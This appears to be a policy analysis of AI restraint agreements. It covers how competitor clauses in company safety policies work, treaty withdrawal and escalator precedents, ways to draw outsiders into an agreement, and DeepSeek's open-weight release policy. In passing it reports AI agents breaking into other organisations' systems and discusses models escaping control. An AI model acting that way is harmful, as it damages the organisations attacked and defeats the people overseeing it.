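Anthropic's policy depends on its position relative to other developers. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave many readers the impression that the company would pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He adds that earlier versions always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

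Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, made the condition much more prominent. It added an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4 in July. The company would still delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead, but it no longer promises to do so without one.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives two reasons for the change in Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could require very burdensome measures or even a pause. Any restraint regime could have this second problem, since members are tempted to overlook conditions that would add to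 their obligations and to be too quick to find conditions that would relax them.

The condition works like a full-withdrawal clause that is easy to trigger, because a competitor only has to come close to Anthropic, not pass it. The competitor may be an outsider or another member of the same regime, such as OpenAI. The promise is therefore weakest in a tight race, when the race model predicts the strongest pressure to cut precautions. Because open-weight models trail by four to seven months, it matters a great deal how many months count as a significant lead.

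Anthropic has nevertheless done more than the clause requires. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models as well as announcing the six-week delay to its next training run. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for its own AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing AI development but still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His position leaves open how much a leader should slow down when an outsider is close. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned a policy framework on the pace of development by that date.

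Google DeepMind attached a looser condition to its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025. It recommended some of the measures to the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if every relevant developer took them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. This condition has no defined trigger and no minimum level of safeguards. OpenAI's clause lists what the company must show before it adjusts anything, whereas Google could cite almost any gap between itself and a competitor as a reason not to adopt a measure.

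### Marginal risk and the falling standard

These clauses rest on marginal risk, the idea that stricter safeguards on a careful developer's model protect nobody if an attacker can get the same help from a careless developer's. OpenAI applies this idea to ordinary releases too. Its internal group considers the risk that other developers' models already pose when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

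The objection is that each release lowers the standard for the next. Suppose that every new model may add 5 per cent to the total risk, because nobody considers 5 per cent meaningful. After ten models the total has risen by

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63 per cent.

Each developer compared its model with what was already available and found little difference. Nobody decided to accept 63 per cent more risk.

One response is to compare models with what was available on a fixed date. OpenAI already does this for part of its framework. It decides whether a model has reached the High level in biology by asking how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Later releases by rivals can't move that threshold, but they can affect OpenAI's decision about safeguards, because OpenAI makes that decision by comparing the model with present risks.

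With a fixed date, after enough open releases, a member would be withholding capabilities that anyone can download, which would hurt its users and benefit no one. A regime could instead let members take outsiders' releases into account but cap the total increase in risk since the agreement began. This would keep small increases from adding up unchecked, if anyone could measure risk well enough to total it. For now, the measurements cover capabilities such as hacking skill, and estimating how much harm those capabilities would lead to is still largely guesswork.

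Members have good reason to treat published weights as a permanent part of the baseline, but not a hosted model's weak safeguards, because the developer may still improve them.

The marginal-risk argument also works better for misuse than for accidents. An attacker needs only one good tool, so a second adds little to the risk of misuse, but each extra developer running a dangerous model adds another chance of an accident. Suppose each developer running a very capable model has a 2 per cent chance a year of a serious escape. If only the outsider runs one, the yearly chance of an escape is 2 per cent. If six members match it and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13 per cent. After the summer of 2026, when agents from two leading American companies broke into other organisations' systems, a regime can't assume that a second dangerous model is harmless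 because one already exists.

### How states leave treaties

States have long put escape clauses in arms treaties. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance (not six, as Finke states). The state alone judges whether its reasons are sufficient, and withdrawal frees it from the whole treaty.

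North Korea is the only state to have used the NPT's withdrawal clause. It gave notice in 1993, reversed its decision before the notice period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003, citing American hostility and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and others still don't accept that withdrawal as valid. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and no member withdrew in response when India and Pakistan openly tested nuclear weapons after it came into force. The NPT is encouraging evidence that a regime can survive advances by outsiders, but many of its members had the protection of nuclear-armed allies, and an AI company has no comparable protection against losing its customers.

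The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a similar clause but a different outcome. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to restrict their defences against each other's missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, mainly because of third parties. George W. Bush argued that the treaty kept his country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which had signed it. Because the treaty had only two members, the withdrawal ended it.

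If a treaty has no escape clause, a state can still invoke the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental changes of circumstances. The change must be unforeseen, affect something that was an essential basis of the state's consent, and radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. An outsider's advance may not meet the last condition, because a member that promised not to train above a limit has the same duty after an outsider passes it, although the duty has become less useful and more burdensome. The International Court of Justice applied the rule strictly in 1997, when Hungary wanted to end a treaty with Slovakia on building dams on the Danube. It found that political change and the project's reduced profitability had not transformed Hungary's obligations radically enough.

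### The naval escalator clauses

Between the world wars, the naval powers tried a less drastic response than withdrawal. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches. In the London treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed the London treaty but did not accept those tonnage limits.

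The British worried about what France and Italy might build, so the parties to the 1930 London Naval Treaty included an "escalator" clause, Article 21. If a member believed that new construction by a power not bound by the treaty's limits materially affected its security, it could tell the others how much more tonnage it needed, and why, and then build it. The other members could then increase their own tonnage in the same class of ship in proportion. The clause let members respond to outsiders without abandoning the agreement. But a French submarine programme could in principle lead Britain to build more, which would entitle Japan and the United States to do the same, even if neither felt threatened by France.

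Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. It also walked out of the next London conference. The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed there in March 1936 kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the limit on guns to 14 inches. The signatories knew that Japan might exceed both limits, and they wrote two clauses for that case.

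Article 4 of the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had not agreed to it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. The refusal was enough to raise it, so no one had to prove what Japan was building. The United States put 16-inch guns on its new battleships. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them to avoid delay, so the member that acted first on the lower limit had the weaker guns.

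Article 25 applied when an outside power authorised, built or acquired a vessel beyond the treaty's limits. Each member could then depart from those limits as far as it thought its security required, but it had to notify the others and consult them to keep the departures small. In February 1938, after reports that Japan was planning much larger battleships, the three governments asked Japan for an assurance that it was not, and Japan declined to give one. Members announced at the end of March that they would use the clause, and on 30 June they signed a protocol that raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain announced that it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being.

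The members had underestimated Japan's new battleships. The *Yamato*, laid down in November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried guns of about 18 inches. Had the members known this, a rule that let them match the outsider exactly would have allowed them far larger ships than the new limit did. The escalator clauses restrained the members quite well, in that the members agreed on a new common limit instead of abandoning limits. The clauses did nothing to restrain Japan. War broke out 14 months after the protocol, so it is hard to say how long the new limit would have lasted.

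AI developers would have less time for such exchanges, because a training run takes months and may leave no sign outside a data centre. Battleships took years to build, so a government that learned of one late could still respond before it sailed.

### Finke's four months

Finke's paper on AI treaties is mainly about when to relax or end one. He imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power of training runs, with some weaker states outside. He separates conditions for raising the cap from conditions for ending the treaty, and judges each by four tests: whether it tracks the real danger, can be verified by the parties, leaves states enough sovereignty, and has worked before. In this scenario, tracking the danger matters most.

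He recommends that the cap last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end the treaty. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members should have time to stay ahead of that state. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed a frontier facility in about four months, so he chooses the shorter figure. Only a little over a quarter of the 86 international agreements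 in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

Under Finke's rule, members who learn of the project on its first day and give notice at once are free to begin training when the outsider's data centre opens. With a 12-month notice period, the outsider could train for eight months before members were free to respond. If members discover the project two months late, the outsider gets a two-month start even under Finke's rule, and a longer one if it rents a finished data centre instead of building its own. Finke acknowledges that construction times may fall, and that his estimate assumes members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power.

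The withdrawal clause scores low on two of Finke's own tests, whether it tracks the danger and whether it can be verified. He recommends it only because an outsider might have a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. His solution is too broad, because a member that withdraws is free of every limit even though the outsider in the scenario has only drawn level with the cap. Finke already expects the parties to raise the cap in steps as conditions allow, which would be a milder response, but he doesn't include an outsider's advance among those conditions. If he did, the result would look much like a naval escalator clause.

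### A worked example

The following rule is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. Members agree to train no model that scores above 100 on a common set of tests. If an outsider's model passes 100, they may train models up to its score and no higher, on these terms:

- an independent body has to confirm the score, by a testing method agreed beforehand;
- the permission lasts 12 months, and the body must test again before renewing it;
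- all existing safeguards remain compulsory;
- members may not publish the weights of any model that scores above 100.

Developers can't aim for an exact score, so a member would have to test its model during training and stop when the model reached the limit.

Suppose an outsider starts selling access to a closed model that scores 106. The testers confirm the score after two months. Members then need about three months to train their own models, so they catch up five months after the launch, with their safeguards intact. If the outsider then reaches 110, the procedure starts again.

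Members therefore advance at the outsider's pace, a few months behind. How much this slows AI development depends on how fast the outsider can advance with nobody ahead to learn from. Suppose the score rises by 14 points a year in an open race, and an outsider alone manages a third of that. The limit then rises by less than 5 points a year, so progress is still about two-thirds slower than in an open race. If the outsider continues at full speed, members gain little except the delay and the safeguards.

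Members also have to accept staying behind the outsider while it keeps advancing. Bessent, for one, would refuse this. In return, if the outsider joins the agreement or withdraws its model, the limit can go back to 100. Members can then switch off their stronger models, because they have kept the weights.

This time the outsider publishes the weights. The testers can examine the model more thoroughly because they can remove its safeguards and train it further, as an attacker would. The model scores 106 as published and 109 after these changes. The limit should rise to 109, because anyone with enough hardware can now obtain a model that capable.

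The 12-month period makes little sense here, because the copies will still exist when it ends and renewal would be a formality. Raising the limit permanently and keeping the other terms would be more honest. Members who need the capability could run the outsider's model behind their own safeguards instead of training their own. Training new models would add little to the risk of misuse but would add to the risk of accidents, so the safeguards should stay compulsory. The ban on publishing still matters because a member's weights might be easier to adapt than the outsider's, or cheaper to run, even if both models score the same.

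Suppose an outsider announces a score of 106, but its model was trained on the published tests and scores only 97 on new problems. If the testers notice, the limit for members stays at 100. If they discover the mistake only four months later, members may already have models that score 106. The limit then returns to 100 and members withdraw those models. The mistake will have allowed models six points above the original limit for a few months, and members will keep whatever they learned about building stronger models.

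Under full withdrawal, the same mistake would have freed members to go to 115 or 130, and a later correction might not have brought them back. Suppose outsiders make ten false claims over the life of an agreement, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of deceiving the testers. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. A single success would release every member under full withdrawal, but under matching it would allow only a limited and mostly reversible rise.

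The opposite mistake, failing to notice that an outsider has pulled ahead, is harder to repair. An outsider may hide a strong model, as Japan hid the *Yamato*, and testers can't score a model they can't examine. Members would then stay at 100 while the outsider worked at 115. Under the 1936 treaty, a missing signature could raise the gun limit, but treating a refusal to be tested as proof of a strong model would be risky, since many weak developers would also refuse. A withdrawal clause with a notice period could remain as a last resort. A member that believed its own intelligence services' report of a hidden model could then leave openly, and the others would have some months to check the claim or persuade it to stay.

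## How can outsiders be persuaded to join?

If the strongest outsider joins the agreement, members may never need a clause about an outsider overtaking them. Persuading that outsider is a smaller task than persuading everyone, since most states can't train a frontier model, though the number that can is growing.

### Whom an agreement needs

An agreement needs to include every state and company that could reach the restricted capability before the agreement expires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the necessary computing power would reach the capability in about two years, and one with a hundredth in about four. A one-year agreement might work with the United States, China and a few others, but Finke's five-year cap would need to include developers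 that nobody now counts as rivals.

At a threefold saving each year, better algorithms would cut the computation needed to train a model 243-fold in five years. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today, the most that the MIRI draft allows, would then take about 4 × 10²¹. The draft requires no approval for a run of that size, and 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, could finish it in roughly three days. No treaty could include everyone who can afford that, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

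Some states' membership matters because their companies supply AI hardware. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If one of these states stays outside the agreement, its companies can sell other outsiders what members refuse to sell them. Countries that host data centres for others, as Thailand allegedly did for Moonshot, matter for the same reason, even if they have no frontier developer.

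### Few members or many

Two governments can agree on terms faster than fifty can, but their agreement leaves more countries out. The terms of a broad agreement drift towards whatever the least willing member will accept. Barrett found that treaties tend to be either small or shallow, which the economist William Nordhaus calls the "small coalition paradox" in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Nordhaus contrasts bottom-up coalitions, which grow as members pursue their own interests, with top-down ones, whose founders first design terms to attract many members and then let each country decide whether to join.

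The MIRI draft is top-down. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. The council can admit more states later, probably those with significant power or some leverage over AI development. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately change a training limit for 30 days, which would be impossible if fifty governments had to approve. Council members also fund the regular budget.

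Limiting the council to two governments keeps decisions quick while letting the membership grow. But only the council can amend the agreement, so other members must accept rules that those two governments can rewrite. Other members may suggest amendments, which the council is free to ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years.

### Waiting for others to join

A government may be willing to restrain its developers only if its rivals do the same. A *minimum-participation clause* addresses this by keeping an agreement from taking effect until enough parties, or certain named ones, have joined. Early signatories risk little because their obligations don't begin until then. But if the clause names a state, that state can block the agreement by refusing to join.

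The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under *Article 16*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of these chemicals in 1986. The rule didn't require any particular country to ratify, so a country could block the treaty alone only if it accounted for more than a third of that consumption. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the rule allowed.

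The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not taken effect. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains that it will do so 180 days after all the states on a list have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* describes the 44 listed states as those that had research or power reactors when diplomats negotiated the text. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have neither signed nor ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In total, 179 states have ratified the treaty.

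Requiring ratification by every state on such a long list was always likely to fail, because each added state was another that might not ratify. Even if each of the 44 states independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so was only about 10 per cent.

A ratification threshold like the Montreal Protocol's would have brought the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force, but it wouldn't have made the United States or China ratify. Ozone was also easier to negotiate, since industry could find substitutes for CFCs and no government thought its survival depended on CFCs.

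The nuclear test ban treaty has done some good even though it hasn't taken effect. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty is only part of the reason, because several nuclear powers had already stopped testing on their own. Its monitoring stations are also working, although nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. An AI agreement could be designed to work in stages, with shared testing and incident reports starting at once and the limit on training starting when enough parties have joined.

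A share of the world's computing power would be a poor threshold by itself for that limit. If American companies owned more than two-thirds of it, the United States could bring the agreement into force without China. Drafters would do better to name both countries and add a threshold for chip production, so that no minor supplier could hold up the others. They would also have to update any list of developers, since one drawn up at Seoul in May 2024 would probably have left out Moonshot.

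### What the ozone treaty offered

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as later amended, makes staying outside costly. Members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. The protocol also provides for bans on products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside could therefore keep making CFCs but lost most of its foreign customers. Members may still trade with a non-member if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits.

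Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay their cuts for ten years, provided they stayed below that level. Richer members finance a Multilateral Fund that pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. If the money or the promised technology doesn't arrive, a developing country can report that it can't meet its obligations, and the other members must consider the matter before they begin proceedings against it.

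Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol. It is hard to say how much the trade bans, the fund, and the falling price of substitutes each contributed.

The exception for non-members that comply would suit AI well, because a state that dislikes the agreement's politics could accept its inspections without signing and keep its access to chips. A fund could pay for secure data centres, inspectors and testing staff, which can all be priced, but it couldn't easily compensate a country for giving up a chance to lead in AI, because nobody knows what that chance is worth.

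The ten-year delay that the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries would work poorly for AI. A small country that kept using CFCs for another decade did little extra damage, but one dangerous AI model could do a great deal wherever it was trained. Most poor countries are also too far below any proposed training limit to need an exemption yet, though they could still use extra time to meet the reporting and inspection rules.

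### Nordhaus's climate club

Members can also use trade to put pressure on a country that makes nothing the agreement restricts. In Nordhaus's climate club, members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions, say 25 dollars a ton, and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from nonmembers. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join.

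His example concerns the United States, which is deciding whether to join a club that all other high-income countries have already joined. With a carbon price of 25 dollars, the results in billions of dollars a year are:

| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff on outsiders, the United States does better by letting others cut emissions. With one, it loses 15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gains 36.7 billion by joining, mostly because it can then charge the tariff itself. The gain from charging the tariff would disappear if every country joined, since no outsiders would be left to pay it. Even without that gain, joining would beat staying out by 7.4 billion.

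Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tried 44 versions of the club, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. No region joined a club without a tariff. At 25 dollars a ton, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation, and at 50 dollars a 5 per cent tariff secured nearly all of them. At 100 dollars, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. With medium tariffs, the 100-dollar target produced a lower average carbon price than the 50-dollar one, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff. A very strict limit on AI could likewise achieve less than a moderate one.

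The analogy with AI is weakest for open weights. Customs can stop or tax a shipment of chips, but anyone can download Kimi K3 without passing customs, and a 10 per cent tariff on a free file is zero. Nordhaus's tariff would still put pressure on the Chinese government, because it applies to all of a country's exports. Chinese furniture makers would face tariffs because of Moonshot's release and might ask the government to prevent the next one. Moonshot itself would pay nothing, and the weights it had already released would stay public whatever the government decided.

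Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he would change trade law to forbid it. China would probably retaliate anyway. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs with its own tariffs and with limits on exports of rare earths, which many electronic goods require. His percentages don't apply to AI either, because they rest on estimates of what it costs to cut emissions. The value of a lead in AI is much harder to estimate and could be far larger.

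According to William Nordhaus's paper "Climate Clubs", one condition for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves. Anyone can download open weights, so an AI agreement should offer its members benefits that outsiders can't get that way.

### What members could receive

Access to computing power fits that condition best. Under the MIRI draft, only members may own or run the chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and they may use them for permitted purposes such as running existing models or developing self-driving cars. The preamble follows the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states that gave up nuclear weapons kept access to peaceful nuclear technology. A member would need a continuing supply of new chips, so the benefit would last as long as its membership.

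The chips also make it easier for a member to break the agreement. The draft puts them in declared, inspected buildings, partly so that other members can disable them if their owner starts a forbidden project. A government might prefer to rent computing power abroad to avoid hosting inspectors, but a foreign government could then cut off its access. After the US government's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, many governments would want at least some of the chips at home.

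Access to members' models is a weaker incentive to join. The draft doesn't require members to share models, and a member can use another's model only if the owner agrees. Even if members did share their best models, outsiders could probably download similar ones within months. Each capable open release therefore weakens this incentive further.

Scher and colleagues also mention security as a benefit but give few details. A security guarantee could mean help against cyberattacks, or a promise to defend members threatened by a state with stronger AI, much as nuclear-armed allies protect many NPT members. Such a promise might appeal to South Korea or Poland, but the United States would hardly make one to China, whose main worry is the United States.

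If members can divide a benefit freely, they may fall out over how to share it. Suppose three countries gain 300 units by cooperating and share them equally. Two could form a majority and vote themselves 110 each, leaving the third with 80. The third could then offer one of them a better deal, and so on. Nordhaus therefore leaves side payments out of his club, although he would exempt the poorest countries from its obligations. The ozone fund suggests that payments can work if rules limit the bargaining. The fund covers only the extra cost of compliance. When consensus fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others.

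### Why Beijing and Washington object

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the proposal. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for "open and inclusive" development. The question had also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security, as Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reported, so Guo may have been answering that claim as much as the proposal to slow down. He didn't say whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries.

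The state-backed Global Times was blunter. Its editorial, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, said that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's development and protect an American monopoly, and that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The suspicion about his motives has some basis, because Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out. A Chinese official who fully accepted the warnings about AI's dangers could still refuse those terms.

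China's government takes some of the dangers seriously. Its cyberspace regulator has updated a safety framework that warns of larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks and of technology that people can no longer control. But Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese AI executives have generally not called for slower development, and that the government sees AI as a source of growth and power.

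Trump's objection is partly that the danger is imaginary. In a call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia on the day of Guo's remarks, he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and said America had to beat China. He suggested the critics were playing into the hands of others, possibly China. At the Shenzhen summit in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. His objection would cover a treaty with binding limits and an international inspection body, but it leaves some room for the voluntary talks already under way.

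The Global Times treats a slowdown as an American plot, while the American president suspects it would help China. Verification could ease the fear that the other side will cheat, but it wouldn't settle who should be ahead when the slowdown begins.

A country that is behind should prefer a cap on AI capability to a limit on the speed of progress, and the leader should prefer the reverse. A speed limit that applied equally to both countries would preserve the American lead. Under a cap at today's American level, Chinese developers could continue at full speed and catch up in about seven months, the average lag that Epoch AI measured.

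Better access to AI chips is probably the inducement that China would value most, but it is also what Amodei and the US government most want to withhold. Washington could release chips gradually to inspected data centres, and stop if inspectors found a violation. This would require China to accept inspectors and the United States to accept a stronger competitor in permitted uses of AI.

### Countries that arrive late

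A country without a frontier developer benefits if others restrain themselves, and at first it loses little by promising not to train models that it couldn't afford anyway. But it fears that the promise will still bind it when it can afford them. India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades because the treaty permanently separates five recognised nuclear powers from everyone else.

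The MIRI draft forbids all its members, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, so none would have a special legal right to build it. But existing developers would keep a practical advantage. By the middle of 2025, they had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computing than the draft would allow. The owners could keep using these models, while a newcomer could not train one of the same size unless the agreement changed. Open weights reduce the newcomer's disadvantage, because it can download many of those models and adapt them within the draft's lower limit on further training.

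Late entrants would also want some say over when the limits end. The draft sets no end date and leaves the decision to the council, though it suggests that the conditions for lifting the restrictions might include years of success in making AI systems safe. Scher and colleagues accept that militarily or economically strong states will join only if it serves their interests, and they leave the choice of which ones get a seat to negotiation. Everyone else would gain more from a voting rule like the ozone fund's than from a conference every three years. But such a rule would end the exclusive control of the United States and China, which is the feature most likely to attract those two countries.

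A fixed expiry date, as in Finke's proposal, would be a simpler way to reassure outsiders. A country that expected to reach the frontier in ten years could sign a five-year agreement without giving up its chance. But the expiry date would worry anyone who thinks the danger will outlast the agreement.

### When a company and its government disagree

A company can join an agreement that its government rejects, as Zhipu did at Seoul, but the government can still prevent it from keeping its promise. Beijing could forbid a Chinese company to admit foreign inspectors, and Washington could order an American one to continue a project it had promised to stop. Competition law may also be an obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel.

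Governments can influence a company based in a country outside the agreement by setting conditions on what it buys and sells. The EU's AI Act already does this for companies that sell in the EU, and a country in the agreement could also let its firms sell chips only to buyers that accept testing. Neither method works on a company that has its own supply of chips and enough customers elsewhere.

In the reverse case, the government has joined but the company objects. A treaty binds the state, which must then pass laws that bind its companies. Under the MIRI draft, each member has to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from training above the limit. Scher and colleagues give two American precedents. Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, and in 1998 it passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had ratified 18 months earlier.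 A similar delay with an AI treaty would be longer than any of the lags between leaders and followers, so governments would need to have the laws ready before the treaty took effect. They might also have to pay compensation, as the US Constitution would require if the government seized privately owned chips.

Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the chips, but China claims it as its territory and would object to it signing as a state. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, which would let inspectors enter Taiwan's chip factories without anyone having to decide whether Taiwan is a country.

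## Have developers outside the agreements limited themselves?

A developer can also limit itself without joining an agreement. Between August and December 2026, five Chinese developers (Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek) restricted what they released or took new precautions before releasing models. Of the five, only Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, though Alibaba, Tencent and reportedly DeepSeek had accepted a Chinese industry body's version of them in 2024.

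DeepSeek's practice changed most visibly. According to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, the company was already testing its models for frontier risks in September 2025 but did not publish the results. That December it released V3.2, whose system card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests) mentioned no safety testing before release. Outsiders couldn't know whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that doing so would be extremely irresponsible. A year later the company had paid for an outside assessment of its strongest model and published rules on when it will let people download one.

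### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a summary of its systemic risk policy on its website on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

DeepSeek assesses publishing a model's weights separately from offering the model through its website and its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Liu reports that before publishing weights, the company tests the model in all four areas without the filters that run on its servers. The tests measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. DeepSeek distinguishes between models that deceive people and models that can but show no inclination to. This distinction is less useful for a downloadable model than for a hosted one, because users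 can train the inclination into a model they have downloaded.

The company then gives the model a level in each area, so one model could be L1 in biology and L3 in cyberattacks.

| Level | Ability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety tests |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a release in stages |
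| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | No publication unless the red-line analysis finds a sufficient margin of safety, which DeepSeek documents internally; committee approval |

A red-line analysis compares the risk remaining after all safeguards with the level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can delay the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities.

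DeepSeek judges the margin itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. Some of the people who decide whether a model is safe to publish may therefore have built it or be responsible for its commercial success. The finding goes into an internal record, so nobody outside can check how wide the margin was. The Seoul commitments have the same weakness, though DeepSeek's policy is more specific about when the developer must make this judgment.

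### If a rival publishes first

The levels depend on what other developers have released, so DeepSeek's obligations can shrink even if its own model doesn't change. Suppose its new model scores 65 on a test of hacking skill, the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek's model is then L2 for cyberattacks. If Moonshot publishes the weights of a model that scores 70 before DeepSeek is ready, DeepSeek's model drops to L1. The model still has to pass the tests without filters, but it no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

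A rival's closed model can similarly move a model from L3 to L2. For example, a DeepSeek model that scores 82 is L3 while the best closed model scores 80, but it becomes L2 once an American company starts selling a closed model that scores 90.

The drop from L2 to L1 follows the usual reasoning about marginal risk, but the drop from L3 to L2 is much harder to defend. The American company's hosted model doesn't give attackers the unsupervised access they would get by downloading DeepSeek's.

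The comparison with the strongest open-weight model also leaves out cost. DeepSeek's cheap Flash models were the most common models on attackers' ARTEX systems, while researchers thought Kimi K3 was too expensive for hackers to run. A cheaper model can therefore contribute more to real attacks than a stronger one, and DeepSeek could still publish the cheaper model as L1.

So far DeepSeek would seldom have had to apply L3, its strictest promise. When CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, it put the model about eight months behind the American frontier in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. L3 might apply first in areas where a model is stronger, but it restricts DeepSeek very little as long as the company stays that far behind overall.

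### Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared a week before DeepSeek published the policy. It examines the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released in August. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed on the fee in advance. Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto any of this work.

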